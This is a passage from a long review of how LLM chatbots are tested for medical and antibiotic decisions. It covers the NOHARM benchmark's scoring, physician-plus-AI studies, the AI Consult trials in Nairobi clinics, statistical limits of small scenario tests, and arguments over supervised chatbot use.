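The grader does well partly because it only has to decide whether a plan includes an action that physicians have already judged harmful or not. Language models are much less reliable when they have to set the standard themselves. *No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) cites a study in which models that assigned their own scores barely agreed with each other (0.042 on a kappa-like scale).

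### Scoring one answer

The benchmark's main score is F1, the combination of precision and recall that Zhang and colleagues used for prescriptions, but with items weighted by severity. A mild item counts 1, a moderate one 8 and a severe one 24, while an uncertain action counts a third. Precision is the weighted share of the given advice that is right, and recall is the weighted share of the right advice that is given. Errors of commission lower precision, and errors of omission lower recall.

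Wu and colleagues illustrate their lists with a simple urinary infection. The actions below follow their example, but the ratings are invented.

| Possible action | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Start nitrofurantoin for five days | 8 | 8 |
| Order a urine test | 7 | 1 |
| Explain when the patient should come back | 7 | 1 |
| Prescribe an opioid for the pain | 2 | 8 |
| Order a scan | 3 | 1 |
| Send the patient to the emergency department | 3 | 1 |

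Suppose a chatbot recommends nitrofurantoin, the urine test and an opioid, but does not say when the patient should come back. Its appropriate recommendations weigh 8 + 1 = 9 out of a possible 10, and the opioid weighs 8.

precision = 9 / (9 + 8) ≈ 0.53

recall = 9 / 10 = 0.90

F1 = (2 × 0.53 × 0.90) / (0.53 + 0.90) ≈ 0.67

Another chatbot recommends the urine test and explains when to come back, but omits the antibiotic. Everything it recommends is right, so its precision is 1. But its recall is only 2/10, and its F1 score is 0.33, half that of the chatbot that prescribed an opioid. A grader who looked only for wrong advice would have preferred the plan without the antibiotic.

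Partly correct actions receive half credit. If a chatbot recommends all three appropriate actions but specifies seven days of nitrofurantoin instead of five, its recall falls from 1 to 0.6.

The weights of 1, 8 and 24 are somewhat arbitrary. Wu and colleagues chose them because the ranking of the systems stayed stable when they tried neighbouring values, not because a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one. The F1 score is therefore useful for comparing systems, but a score of 0.8 has no direct meaning for a patient. The other main measure, the share of cases in which a plan contains a potentially severe error of either kind, is easier to interpret.

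### Severe errors and omissions

That share ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Klaus and MacCarthy (2026) name the best and worst general models in *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them*, and AMBOSS names the best system overall in *Independent benchmark* (2026), a company announcement.

| Plan | Cases with potential for severe harm |
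|---|---|
| Doing nothing at all | 37% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, the worst general model | 24.6% |
| GPT-5.5, the best general model | 8.9% |
| AMBOSS LiSA, a clinical search tool | 2.9% |

Every system did better than doing nothing. A plan to do nothing can only contain omissions, so its 37% severe error rate is also the share of cases with an action that all three physicians thought dangerous to leave out. More than 80% of all severe errors were omissions, and the share was larger among the weaker systems. Llama 4 Maverick therefore probably left out a vital action in half to two-thirds of the cases that required one. For GPT-5.5, the figure was at most about a quarter.

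Nearly all the systems had lower recall than precision. The general models scored higher when Wu and colleagues told them to be complete, so the models had been leaving out some actions they were able to recommend. The same instruction made the clinical search tools worse, probably because their developers had already given them detailed instructions.

A longer list of recommendations is not always safer. In an earlier version of the study, GPT-5 became safer when the researchers' prompt led it to recommend more, but Gemini 2.5 Flash, which already recommended a great deal, became less safe. Longer lists also cost money, which the benchmark does not measure. Cheng (2026), in *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs*, reports that the tests and referrals LLMs recommended in 200 cases cost 3.2 times as much as the physicians' care.

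The four clinical search tools, which use RAG, had the lowest rates of severe error. Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in severe errors among the four (AMBOSS, OpenEvidence, Doximity Ask and Glass Health), although AMBOSS advertises that its tool came first. In October, Phull (2026), Doximity's chief medical officer, announced in *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety* that Doximity's tool had also beaten two newer general models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.

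Researchers have not settled whether clinical tools are better in general. Wu and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in *Nature Medicine* by Vishwanath and colleagues that, by contrast, found general models ahead of specialised tools on medical benchmarks. Clinical tools may gain most on questions like these, where completeness matters and a guideline works as a checklist. Users may also get worse answers than the scores suggest. When Wu and colleagues typed the original 100 cases into some of the products by hand, as a doctor would, the answers scored lower than those the same products gave through their automated connections. The two rounds were up to two months apart, so product updates may explain part of the gap.

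All the systems also scored lower on the reworded cases, though the clinical tools lost less. The researchers tracked each system's worst score as they added variants, and a worst score can only fall or stay the same with more attempts. Some of the decline would therefore have appeared even if they had repeated the original case unchanged. It makes little difference to a patient whether a bad answer came from the wording or from chance.

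Another benchmark, *IatroBench* (2026), also measures omissions, on a scale from 0 (no harm) to 4. In ten scenarios about the "golden hour", the period just after an emergency begins, Llama 4 averaged 2.3, GPT-5.2 0.7 and Claude Opus 0.5. In nine scenarios about harm reduction, GPT-5.2 averaged 1.8, with one answer scoring 4, while Claude Opus averaged 0.7. How much a model leaves out may therefore depend on the kind of case. Only ten of NOHARM's original cases came from infectious diseases, too few to show whether the ranking of the systems would hold for infections.

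Wu and colleagues also had models check each other's plans. Plans improved by an average of 2.6 percentage points more when a different model reviewed them than when the same model did. Adding models did not always help, and some combinations did worse than their best model alone.

### How seriously to take the rates

The grader is strict about wording. If a plan reads "start nitrofurantoin once the urine test confirms infection", a doctor will order the test, but the grader may record it as missing because the plan never explicitly recommends it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Many of the omissions also concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor may not expect a chatbot to spell out. The true rates of dangerous omission are therefore probably lower than the published rates.

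Strict grading is less of a problem when comparing systems, because the same grader marked them all. The rankings stayed broadly the same when the researchers excluded whole categories of action, such as counselling or referrals. The grader runs on Gemini, so its makers might have favoured their own company's models, but OpenAI's models still came out strongest when either Gemini or Claude did the grading.

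The kind of patient matters more for antibiotic decisions. The benchmark covered outpatients with puzzling, mostly non-urgent problems. The woman with the catheter needs antibiotics, blood cultures and source control within hours, so doing nothing would be far more dangerous for her than for the average patient in the benchmark. The benchmark contains no evidence on whether a model would do better with her, since sepsis is a well-documented emergency, or worse, because her plan has more parts that it could omit.

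The NOHARM cases are also not typical of what people ask chatbots, because every one was hard enough for a doctor to consult a specialist. Klaus and MacCarthy therefore stretch the result when they write that GPT-5.5's answers about health could cause severe harm almost one time in ten. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa cite a test closer to the public's risk, in which physicians checked chatbots' answers to 222 patient questions and found 5% to 13% of the answers unsafe. Those models were older, and "unsafe" is a broader category than "severe".

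NOHARM is also too lenient about antibiotics, because the physicians rated only harm to the patient in the case, not to later patients. A needlessly broad antibiotic could therefore receive a mild harm rating or none. A system could do well on NOHARM and still overtreat in the way De Vito's panel found in a quarter of answers.

### 101 doctors and GPT-5.4

A model's error can reach the patient only if the doctor acts on it, so Wu and colleagues also tested 101 fully qualified US physicians in general fields such as internal, family and emergency medicine. Each doctor wrote plans for six of the benchmark's cases. For two cases, they could use the internet and medical references but no AI. For another two, they had a chat window connected to GPT-5.4, which was the strongest model in April 2026 when prompted to be complete. For the last two, they could use anything, including commercial AI tools.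 The automatic grader scored all 606 plans against the same lists.

In this crossover design, every doctor works under every condition and so serves as their own comparison. But one condition can affect the next. A doctor who has seen a thorough plan from GPT-5.4 may write a fuller one for the next case without AI, which would hide some of AI's benefit. The researchers varied the order of the conditions to limit this.

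Doctors scored modestly higher when they had access to AI, whether GPT-5.4 or tools of their own choice, but they still scored below many AI systems working alone, including the leading general models. This was partly because many doctors hardly used the help. Only 72 of the 101 sent GPT-5.4 any messages, in 222 cases altogether, and they averaged 1.8 messages per case. Doctors who sent more messages did not score higher.

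Plans written with AI scored well above plans written without it, and the gap was wider than in the comparison by assigned condition. Some of the gap may reflect who chose to use AI and on which cases, so the comparison by assigned condition is the safer estimate of AI's benefit.

The chat records also show that doctors often left out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested, and included some that it had missed. Wu and colleagues calculated what would have happened if each doctor had kept their own plan and added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations. The combined plans would have scored higher than either the doctors or GPT-5.4 in the same conversations. However, they made this calculation afterwards, using a score that rewards completeness, and a real doctor would also have to read and judge every addition.

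The low scores do not necessarily mean that the doctors would have treated the patients badly. Doctors often do things at the bedside without writing them down, and someone writing a sixth plan for a study has reasons to be brief, as De Vito's specialists probably did on their open questions. The instructions asked both doctors and models for complete plans, but fatigue could have shortened only the doctors' plans.

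### Trials with earlier models

A table published with *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a commentary in *Nature Medicine*, summarises three earlier studies of older models that compared doctors alone, doctors with a model, and the model alone. Goh and colleagues ran two of them, one on diagnosis in 2024 and one on management (deciding what to do next) in 2025. McDuff and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors' ten most likely diagnoses included the right one.

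| Trial | Doctors and cases | Model | Doctors alone | Doctors with model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh 2024, diagnosis | 50 doctors, 6 cases | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| McDuff 2025, diagnosis | 20 doctors, 302 cases | PaLM 2, adapted for medicine | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Goh 2025, management | 92 doctors, 5 cases | GPT-4 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |

In the 2024 trial, GPT-4 scored 18 points above the doctors, but access to it raised their scores by only two points, a difference that could be chance. In the 2025 trial, GPT-4 was eight points ahead, and the doctors who used it gained seven. The difference in tasks may be one reason. To benefit from a better diagnosis, doctors have to give up the one they have already formed, but they can add a suggested test or follow-up visit to their existing plan. The two trials used only 11 cases between them, though, so a few unusual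 cases could account for the contrast.

*Better Together* (2025), a trial from the Boston hospital Beth Israel Deaconess (BIDMC), reports that doctors using GPT-4 performed better but spent nearly two minutes longer on each case. The share of answers that could have caused mild to moderate harm was 3.7% with GPT-4 and 5.3% without it. The potential for severe harm was nearly identical in the two groups, but severe errors are rare, so a trial of 92 doctors and five cases would be unlikely to show a difference.

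The gap is wider with newer models. In a 2026 study by Brodeur and colleagues, also in the commentary's table, OpenAI's o1 scored 89% on management reasoning and doctors scored 34%. The study did not test doctors working with o1, so it cannot show how much of the gap they would have closed. All these trials used written case summaries that someone else had prepared.

### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

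The best evidence from real patients comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training plus a supervised year and see patients on their own. Penda built AI Consult, a tool that connects its electronic records to GPT-4o.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes why Penda redesigned its decision support tool. In the 2024 version, clinicians had to click a button to ask for feedback. They did so in only about 60% of visits, and reviewers found many cases in which clinicians had not acted on correct advice. In the January 2025 version, GPT-4o reviews the record each time the clinician finishes a field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines. A green tick means no concern, and a yellow bell marks a comment that the clinician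 can choose to read. A red alert opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

Penda found it difficult to decide when to interrupt clinicians. Too many alerts cause alert fatigue, in which people dismiss them without reading. Early red alerts often flagged incomplete patient histories, and Penda relaxed that rule because its clinicians could not realistically record so much. It also moved the checks earlier in the visit, because clinicians found it awkward to change course after explaining the plan to the patient. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, because advice from a slower reasoning model might have come too late to use.

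Korom and colleagues compared clinicians with and without the new version over 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who reviewed records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. One clinician, for example, cancelled an unnecessary antibiotic after a red alert. The paper also reports that the tool prevented 7.2 treatment errors per 100 visits. If that is 13% of all treatment errors, clinicians made one in about 55% of visits without the tool and about 48% with it. The tool helped, but most errors remained. Nearly all of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

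*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial of AI Consult at 16 Penda clinics. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not.

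After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the result because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the largest clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest and that the tool was safe. None of the 33 hospital admissions and deaths in the trial appeared to result from it.

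In a primary care trial of an AI support tool, reviewers read 2,000 of the records and were more likely to approve the diagnosis and treatment plan when the clinician had the tool. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* presents this as better decision-making. The difference may partly reflect better documentation, since the tool prompts clinicians to fill in what they have left out, and a fuller record makes the same decision look better justified.

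Antibiotic prescribing did not measurably improve with the tool. Among patients with a temperature of at least 38 °C, clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 76% with the tool and 79% without it. Reviewers judged the treatment correct in 42% of cases with the tool and 46% without it, counting cases where the clinician rightly withheld antibiotics. Among patients who needed an antibiotic, 5 of 29 prescriptions were poor or unsafe with the tool and 14 of 48 without it, too few to tell whether the rates differ.

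Potential harm was also far more common than observed harm in these clinics. By the estimate above, roughly half of the visits contained a treatment error, yet treatment failed in only about 2% of the trial's patients. The two studies used different definitions, but that cannot explain so large a gap. Most illnesses in primary care get better by themselves, even after a mistake. NOHARM's rates likewise count plans that could injure someone, and Wu and colleagues warn against treating them as rates of real injury. Hospital patients are less likely to recover from a mistake on their own, because an error that a patient with a cold would never notice could kill a patient with sepsis.

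### Accepting bad advice and ignoring good advice

People who work with an accurate machine tend to accept its suggestions even when they are wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. Wu and colleagues point out that better systems can make this worse. A doctor who rarely catches a chatbot making errors may stop checking its answers.

The trials mostly found the opposite problem. Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 of the red alerts from Nairobi:

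| Red alerts reviewed (1,000) | Number |
|---|---|
| Advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 918 |
| Neutral | 40 |
| Somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 42 |
| Clinician followed the advice fully | 195 |
| Clinician followed it partly | 573 |
| Clinician did not follow it | 232 |
| Experts thought the clinician's response was not justified | 716 |

Only 82 of the alerts contained neutral or unsafe advice, so at least 634 of the 716 unjustified responses were to advice that the experts considered sound. In nearly all of those, the clinician must have ignored the advice or followed only part of it. A clinical officer quoted by Michigan Public (2026) described a case in which the tool helped. She heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant, and credits AI Consult with helping her catch a possible heart defect that she would have missed on any other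 day, which a specialist confirmed.

A clinician who seems to ignore advice to order a test may know that the patient cannot afford it, or may have done it without recording it. The experts saw only the record, so 716 may be too high. Even so, a tool helps little if clinicians fully follow its advice only two times in ten, even when that advice is sound nine times in ten.

These trials found little automation bias, but that is weak evidence that it is rare. In NOHARM's randomised study, doctors wrote 202 plans with GPT-5.4 assigned to help them. If GPT-5.4 made severe errors about as often as GPT-5.5 does, around 18 of those cases would have involved one, spread among many doctors who knew that the researchers were grading them. To measure automation bias, researchers have to plant errors, as Dratsch and colleagues (2023), cited by Wu and colleagues, did with mammograms. Radiologists at every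 level of experience did worse when the computer suggested the wrong category.

Suppose that a doctor is right about 70 patients in 100, a chatbot is right about 90, and their mistakes are unrelated. A doctor who always copies the chatbot gets 90 right, and one who always ignores it gets 70. A doctor who could always tell which of the two was right would fail only when both were wrong, which happens in 0.3 × 0.1 = 3% of patients, and would get 97 right. No real doctor can do this perfectly, but the calculation shows why a team can in principle do better than either member alone, and why Wu's combined plans did.

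The weak point is the assumption that the doctor's mistakes and the chatbot's are unrelated. Seugling (2026), in *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up*, describes the argument, made in a *JAMA Internal Medicine* paper, that a clinician's reasoning errors and a chatbot's add to each other instead of cancelling out. The chatbot's answer depends on what the doctor types, so a doctor who has already settled on pneumonia will probably describe a patient with pneumonia. Committing to a choice before seeing the tool's advice, as Waldock's prescribers did, does not correct that description. If the doctor treating the woman after bowel surgery overlooks her catheter, the chatbot probably will too, and the doctor may take the matching plans as confirmation.

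## How much scenario tests can prove

Trials like the one in Nairobi, in which clinicians used a model while treating their own patients, are rare. Most of the evidence about chatbots and infections comes from scenario tests, where nobody acts on the advice. Such a test can prove that a model makes a particular mistake, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the model would make that mistake on a ward, or of whether patients would do better if their doctors used it.

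### Two reviews, partly of the same studies

Gorenshtein and colleagues searched four databases for studies published up to September 2025 and kept 31 of the 6,060 records they found. They rated each study with QUADAS-AI, a checklist for tests of diagnostic accuracy. The checklist covers how the researchers chose patients, ran the test and decided on the correct answer, and whether every patient went through the same steps. Of the 31 studies, 24 (77%) had a high risk of bias, which means that their design could have skewed the results, though the results may still be correct.

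The rating depends almost entirely on the choice of patients. All 24 studies had a high risk there, mainly because the researchers had used written cases or questions drawn from guidelines instead of consecutive real patients. On the other three points, the raters gave most studies a low risk. That seems generous, because their own list of weaknesses includes several that affect how a study marks its answers:

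| Weakness | Studies (of 31) |
|---|---|
| No blinding | 24 (77%) |
| Written or curated cases | 21 (68%) |
| Correctness judged by a guideline, without the clinical context | 14 (45%) |
| No comparison with experts | 12 (39%) |
| Fewer than 50 cases | 11 (35%) |

(The review's discussion gives the share with written cases as 58%, but 21 of 31 is 68%.) Most of the researchers also entered each question only once, so they could not tell whether the chatbot would give the same answer again.

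In the review, 28 of the 31 studies (90%) documented a safety concern. That figure doesn't show how often answers were unsafe, because a study of 100 questions will almost always contain at least one incomplete reply, however good the model is. Rates within studies were lower. In one, 7 of 68 answers (10%) were substandard and posed a serious health risk. The average agreement with specialists, about 50%, should also be read with caution. It includes two studies of 100 cases each with identical agreement (51%) and kappa (0.48), which suggests that the reviewers may have counted one study twice.

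AlGain and colleagues searched for studies up to October 2024 and included 23, of which only six tested LLMs. The other 17 tested older kinds of decision support, such as programs that predict resistance from hospital records. The reviewers scored every study on a 28-point scale designed for clinical research and rated half as moderate quality and the rest as fair to low. They concluded that the older software was promising and that LLMs were not yet reliable enough for complex cases.

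That contrast is partly due to how researchers had tested the two groups. All five randomised trials in the review compared the older software with usual care, measuring outcomes such as days of antibiotic treatment. Nobody had yet tested the LLMs in that way, and their results came mostly from experts marking free-text answers.

The two reviews agree that LLMs should not make these decisions without a specialist, but they are not independent, because three of the six LLM studies in AlGain's review are also among the 31 in Gorenshtein's. One of the other three found that up to 80% of ChatGPT's answers about children were incomplete or incorrect. Gorenshtein's review excluded studies that focused on children, so its findings can't be assumed to apply to them.

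### What eight, 15 or 44 cases can show

Suppose that ChatGPT had made no dangerous mistake in the eight scenarios of the first Liverpool test. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of getting through n cases without a failure would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the failure rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A chatbot that makes no errors in eight cases could still have a true error rate of about 31%, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit (1 − 0.05^(1/8)). For 15 cases, the number of prescriptions that Waldock's group found accurate with Ask Eolas, the limit is about 18%. It falls to 3% after 100 cases without an error and to 1% after about 300. For error-free tests of more than about 30 cases, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same limit.

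When a test does find failures, the true rate could be lower or higher than the observed one. In Maillard's Paris study, seven of GPT-4's 44 plans were harmful, or 15.9%. A standard method, the Wilson interval, keeps every rate p that lies close enough to this result:

|0.159 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / 44)

The square root is the typical chance error in a sample of 44, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin that covers 95% of samples. The inequality holds for rates between about 8% and 29%, so GPT-4 might produce harmful plans for as few as one in 12 such patients or for more than one in four.

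Comparing two chatbots takes more cases still. Suppose that one gives harmful advice in 10% of cases and the other in 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a researcher needs about

7.85 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95) / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

cases for each chatbot, where 7.85 is the standard factor for an 80% chance and a 5% significance level. Giving both chatbots the same cases reduces the number, but a test of 40 or 50 cases will usually miss such a difference.

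These limits allow only for chance, and they assume that the cases are a random sample of the patients doctors would use the chatbot for. The Paris patients were consecutive, so the range of 8% to 29% is informative about similar patients at that hospital, with GPT-4 as it was in April 2023. Eight invented scenarios are not a sample of any group of patients, so a failure rate among them can't be applied directly to a ward.

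### Choices that raise or lower the score

Gorenshtein and colleagues expect written cases to overstate how well a model would do in practice, because such cases leave out the ambiguity and incomplete notes of real work. But test writers can make cases harder than ordinary work by building in a trap or choosing only puzzling patients, as in the NOHARM benchmark.

The prompt can matter as much as the model. Alzyood and colleagues got better results from GPT-5.1 when they told it to check every rule strictly, but a hurried doctor is more likely to ask for a plain yes or no. If researchers refine a prompt on the same cases they use to report its score, the published score will overstate how well the model works, even for doctors who copy the prompt.

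Graders who know which answers came from a chatbot may mark them differently. Gorenshtein and colleagues expect this to favour the new technology. The bias could also go the other way, since infection specialists have a reason to be strict with a tool that could replace them.

Using a guideline as the standard favours answers that resemble guidelines. This is a particular problem in the Bucharest comparison of GPT-5.2 with hospital doctors. Only the doctors broke the rules on broad antibiotics in 76 admissions, and only GPT-5.2 did in 16. But Antonie and colleagues wrote those rules for the study, and they note that a model tends to fall back on guideline-like defaults when the record contains no explicit warning sign. A guideline can also count against a model, as Oxford's guideline did against GPT-5.4.

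What a score means depends on what ChatGPT is compared with. *AI-Generated Antibiotic Therapies for Acute Periprosthetic Joint Infections with Implant Retention* compares ChatGPT running on GPT-5 with an expert consensus, using invented patients with infected artificial joints. The researchers conclude that ChatGPT could help in simpler cases when specialist advice is hard to get. To support that conclusion, they would need to compare ChatGPT with the doctor who would otherwise decide alone.

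Suppose that specialists give acceptable advice in 95% of cases, a chatbot in 70% and the doctor on duty in 55% (these numbers are invented). The chatbot looks dangerous compared with the specialists, but a hospital with no specialist might do better with it, provided that the doctor could spot its worst mistakes. Nguyen's comparison with family doctors and the Bucharest study are closer to that situation than most scenario tests.

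Disagreement among specialists also limits how high a chatbot can score. In half of the cases that Harris and colleagues put to specialists, no treatment got half of the votes. Even a chatbot that always chose the most popular treatment would have disagreed with most of the specialists in those cases, and it would probably have been marked wrong if one specialist's answer were the standard. An average agreement of about 50% with specialists is therefore hard to judge without knowing how often specialists agree with one another on the same cases.

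### Results for models that doctors no longer use

*When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) measures how old LLMs are by the time research on them is published, using 1,845 publications that compared LLMs. The median model was 474 days old when the paper appeared online. The share of papers testing a model at least a year old rose from 16% in 2023 to 69% in 2026 (up to 28 November). A quarter of the 2026 papers tested models that had been out for nearly three years or longer.

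*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) analysed 11,628 records of medical publications in the PubMed database, dated January 2023 to June 2026. The delay between the release of a study's newest model and the study's publication grew from about four months to about 18. Only 2.5% of the records described a randomised, controlled or prospective study. The randomised trials tested models about 14 months older than those in other studies, and 62% of the trials tested a model family that its developer had discontinued.

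Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the lag behind current models more to the choice of model than to the slowness of trials. Among studies of model families still under development, randomised trials lagged no further behind than other designs. Researchers could therefore reduce the lag by choosing a current family at the start.

The Nairobi trial shows the rest of the delay. The last patient joined in July 2025, and the journal received the paper in December and accepted it in June 2026. By then OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o, the model used in the trial, from ChatGPT. Agweyu and colleagues advise readers to treat their result as a benchmark for its time, not a fixed measure of what LLMs can do.

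An old finding still holds for a better model if its cause lies outside the model. No model can account for a catheter that nobody mentioned, or apply a hospital guideline that it was never given. The clinicians in Nairobi ignored much of the good advice they saw for reasons such as workload and habit, which would probably remain with a newer model, although they might come to trust one that was right more often.

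Percentages measured on one model do not carry over to later models. The 16% rate of harmful plans in the Paris test is not an estimate for GPT-6.2, and a hospital cannot rely on 2024 product rankings to decide which one to buy now. Specific tendencies can also disappear in newer models. Overtreatment was common in De Vito's 2024 test, but GPT-5.2 chose narrower first antibiotics than the doctors in Bucharest did, although the tasks were different.

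Results for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 show that omissions and poor inference have become less common but still occur. Only a new test can show how often the latest model makes these errors. The easiest way is to rerun the old cases, which is possible only if the original researchers published them. But published cases may end up in the training data of later models, so a hospital also needs some cases that it has kept private.

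### What a stronger test would contain

A stronger test would include every patient with a suspected infection over a set period. The Bucharest researchers came fairly close by screening admissions in random order, but they left out 262 patients who had received no antibiotics in the first 24 hours. So their study cannot show whether GPT-5.2 would have started antibiotics in patients whom the doctors had rightly left untreated.

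Antonie and colleagues propose a prospective "shadow" study, in which the model makes its recommendations while patients are being treated, but the staff do not see them. The model would receive only the facts recorded by that point, and its recommendations could not harm anyone. The researchers would enter each case several times, ideally with different doctors describing the patient. They would then give graders the recommendations of the model, the treating doctors and a specialist in the same format, without saying who or what made each one.

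A shadow study cannot show what happens when doctors act on an LLM's advice. *Performance Gains of LLMs With Humans* (2025) calls for randomised trials like those for medical devices. These trials would compare an LLM with standard care and check whether it works equally well for all groups of patients and makes clear when it is uncertain.

The Nairobi trial shows how researchers can measure patient outcomes. Staff telephoned patients after three and 14 days without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The researchers counted treatment as failed if a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed emergency care or was harmed, for example by a missed diagnosis. Two family doctors independently reviewed each reported event, also without knowing which group the patient was in, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers randomised clinicians instead of patients because a clinician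 could not realistically switch between using the tool and working as if it did not exist.

The trial's main limitation was its size. Agweyu and colleagues aimed for 9,000 patients, enough to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. Only 31 of the 9,347 patients they analysed died or went to hospital, and detecting a modest change in events that rare would take more than 100,000 patients. A trial in severe infection could be much smaller. If 20% of patients died with usual care and 15% with the chatbot, it would need about 900 patients in each group, according to the formula for comparing two chatbots. A trial that randomised doctors or wards would need more patients, since patients of the same doctor tend to have similar results.

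Researchers have already run trials of this kind with simpler software. In two US trials called INSPIRE, prompts appeared when doctors ordered antibiotics for hospital patients. AlGain and colleagues report that the prompts cut days of broad-spectrum treatment by 28.4% in pneumonia and 17.4% in urinary infections, with no significant difference in safety outcomes. NIH Collaboratory's *INtelligent Stewardship Prompts to Improve Real-time Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients* describes two more trials, on abdominal and skin infections, which ran through 2023. A chatbot trial could measure the same outcomes.

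### Trials registered or under way

Several registered trials have some of these features, but the two described here test tools that are not chatbots. *TREATment of Lower Respiratory Tract Infection in Selected Hospitals* is the plan for a 765-patient trial in Sri Lanka of a tool that estimates whether a chest infection is viral or bacterial. The trial has a stepped-wedge design, in which all the wards begin with usual care and switch to the tool at different times. Another trial, listed on the clinical trial website Decentrialz, is recruiting patients with suspected sepsis to test software that predicts the risk of resistant bacteria.

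Another randomised trial, listed by Syfrah, tests whether warnings and colour-coded confidence signals make doctors less likely to accept wrong advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The doctors work on six written cases, so the trial can measure automation bias but not harm to patients.

A trial at Tri-Service General Hospital in Taiwan comes closer to everyday prescribing. According to its public registry entry, ISRCTN's *Testing a new AI tool to improve antibiotic prescriptions* (2024), the completed trial compares doctors' decisions with and without AI support. *Point-of-Care AI Assistance and Critical Care Outcomes* is a planned randomised trial that, judging by its title, will measure patient outcomes. It was not yet recruiting in May 2026, and it is unclear from the registered title whether the AI model is an LLM. Microsoft's planned Boston study of MAI-DxO will compare assessments, not the results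 of treatment.

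## Conditions for using chatbots in antibiotic decisions

Doctors can already ask a chatbot about antibiotics on their phones, so hospitals have to set rules before trials have measured how the advice affects patients with serious infections. Infection specialists have argued about those rules since 2023. They largely agree on the chatbots' faults, and much of their disagreement is about what a chatbot would replace.

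### The case against chatbot consultations

Schwartz, Link and colleagues (2023) argued in *Black Box Warning* that the LLMs of the time were not safe for specialist consultations. They asked GPT-3.5 to plan treatment for a patient with HIV and cryptococcal meningitis. Much of the plan was sound, including the antifungal drugs, but it advised starting HIV treatment within two weeks of starting those drugs. In a randomised trial, more patients had died when they started HIV treatment after one to two weeks than when they waited at least five. The plan also relied mainly on drugs to lower the pressure inside the skull and mentioned draining fluid only as something to consider, although guidelines call for drainage.

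Researchers at Microsoft had proposed using GPT-4 to check other models' output, so Schwartz and colleagues asked it to review the plan. GPT-4 called the plan comprehensive and consistent with guidelines. When they asked about the timing of HIV treatment, it cited a World Health Organization guideline that strongly recommends the opposite. It acknowledged the trial's result only after they named the trial, so a doctor who did not already know the answer would probably not have got it.

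Schwartz's group expected doctors to miss such errors because of automation bias. They cite a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. Chatbots can also accept a doctor's mistakes. In the Liverpool test, ChatGPT did not challenge a request for tablets that would let a patient with "*Streptococcus aureus*" in the blood go home. No such bacterium exists, and doctors usually treat *Staphylococcus aureus* in the blood with antibiotics through a drip, at least at first.

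They also objected that the models lacked local context, that nobody could trace how a model had reached its answer, and that training texts could pass on bias against some groups of patients. They wanted doctors to limit their use of LLMs in medical decisions until better versions had passed rigorous clinical validation.

A few examples from GPT-3.5 cannot show how often current models fail, and chatbots can now retrieve the local guideline. A second model also seems to be a better safeguard than it was in 2023, since plans in the NOHARM study improved more when a different model reviewed them. But chatbots still need clinical validation for severe infections, because the Nairobi trial tested a chatbot's advice in primary care, where most patients recover anyway.

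### The case for supervised use

Giacobbe, Marelli and colleagues, in *Large language models for antibiotic prescribing and antimicrobial stewardship*, describe a consultation in which an LLM-based assistant summarises the patient's record before the specialist arrives. At the bedside, it records new information and suggests further questions. It then drafts a prescription and gives its reasons, and the specialist revises the draft. They argue that this could spare specialists from searching through notes, and that antibiotic resistance makes the opportunity too important to miss.

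Many hospitals have no specialist to revise a chatbot's draft. *The Receding Specialty of Infectious Diseases and Implications for U.S. Healthcare* suggests that AI could fill gaps in care in under-resourced areas. Even a flawed chatbot might help there if the doctor would otherwise work alone.

Schwartz and colleagues reply that hospitals could use a chatbot as an excuse for poor care, for example by not transferring patients to larger centres. Specialist consultations improve outcomes in several serious infections, and nobody had shown that consulting an LLM does the same. The danger is greatest when a hospital could have consulted a specialist but buys software instead. *The Receding Specialty* also raises the possibility that hospitals may invest in AI instead of hiring.

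Another option is for specialists to review antibiotic orders remotely. *Evolution of technology and disparities in antimicrobial stewardship* (Maguire, Clary and colleagues, 2026) cites a Brazilian programme in which specialists did this through a secure website, and the share of appropriate prescriptions rose significantly. A chatbot could prepare cases for such a service so that each specialist could cover more hospitals.

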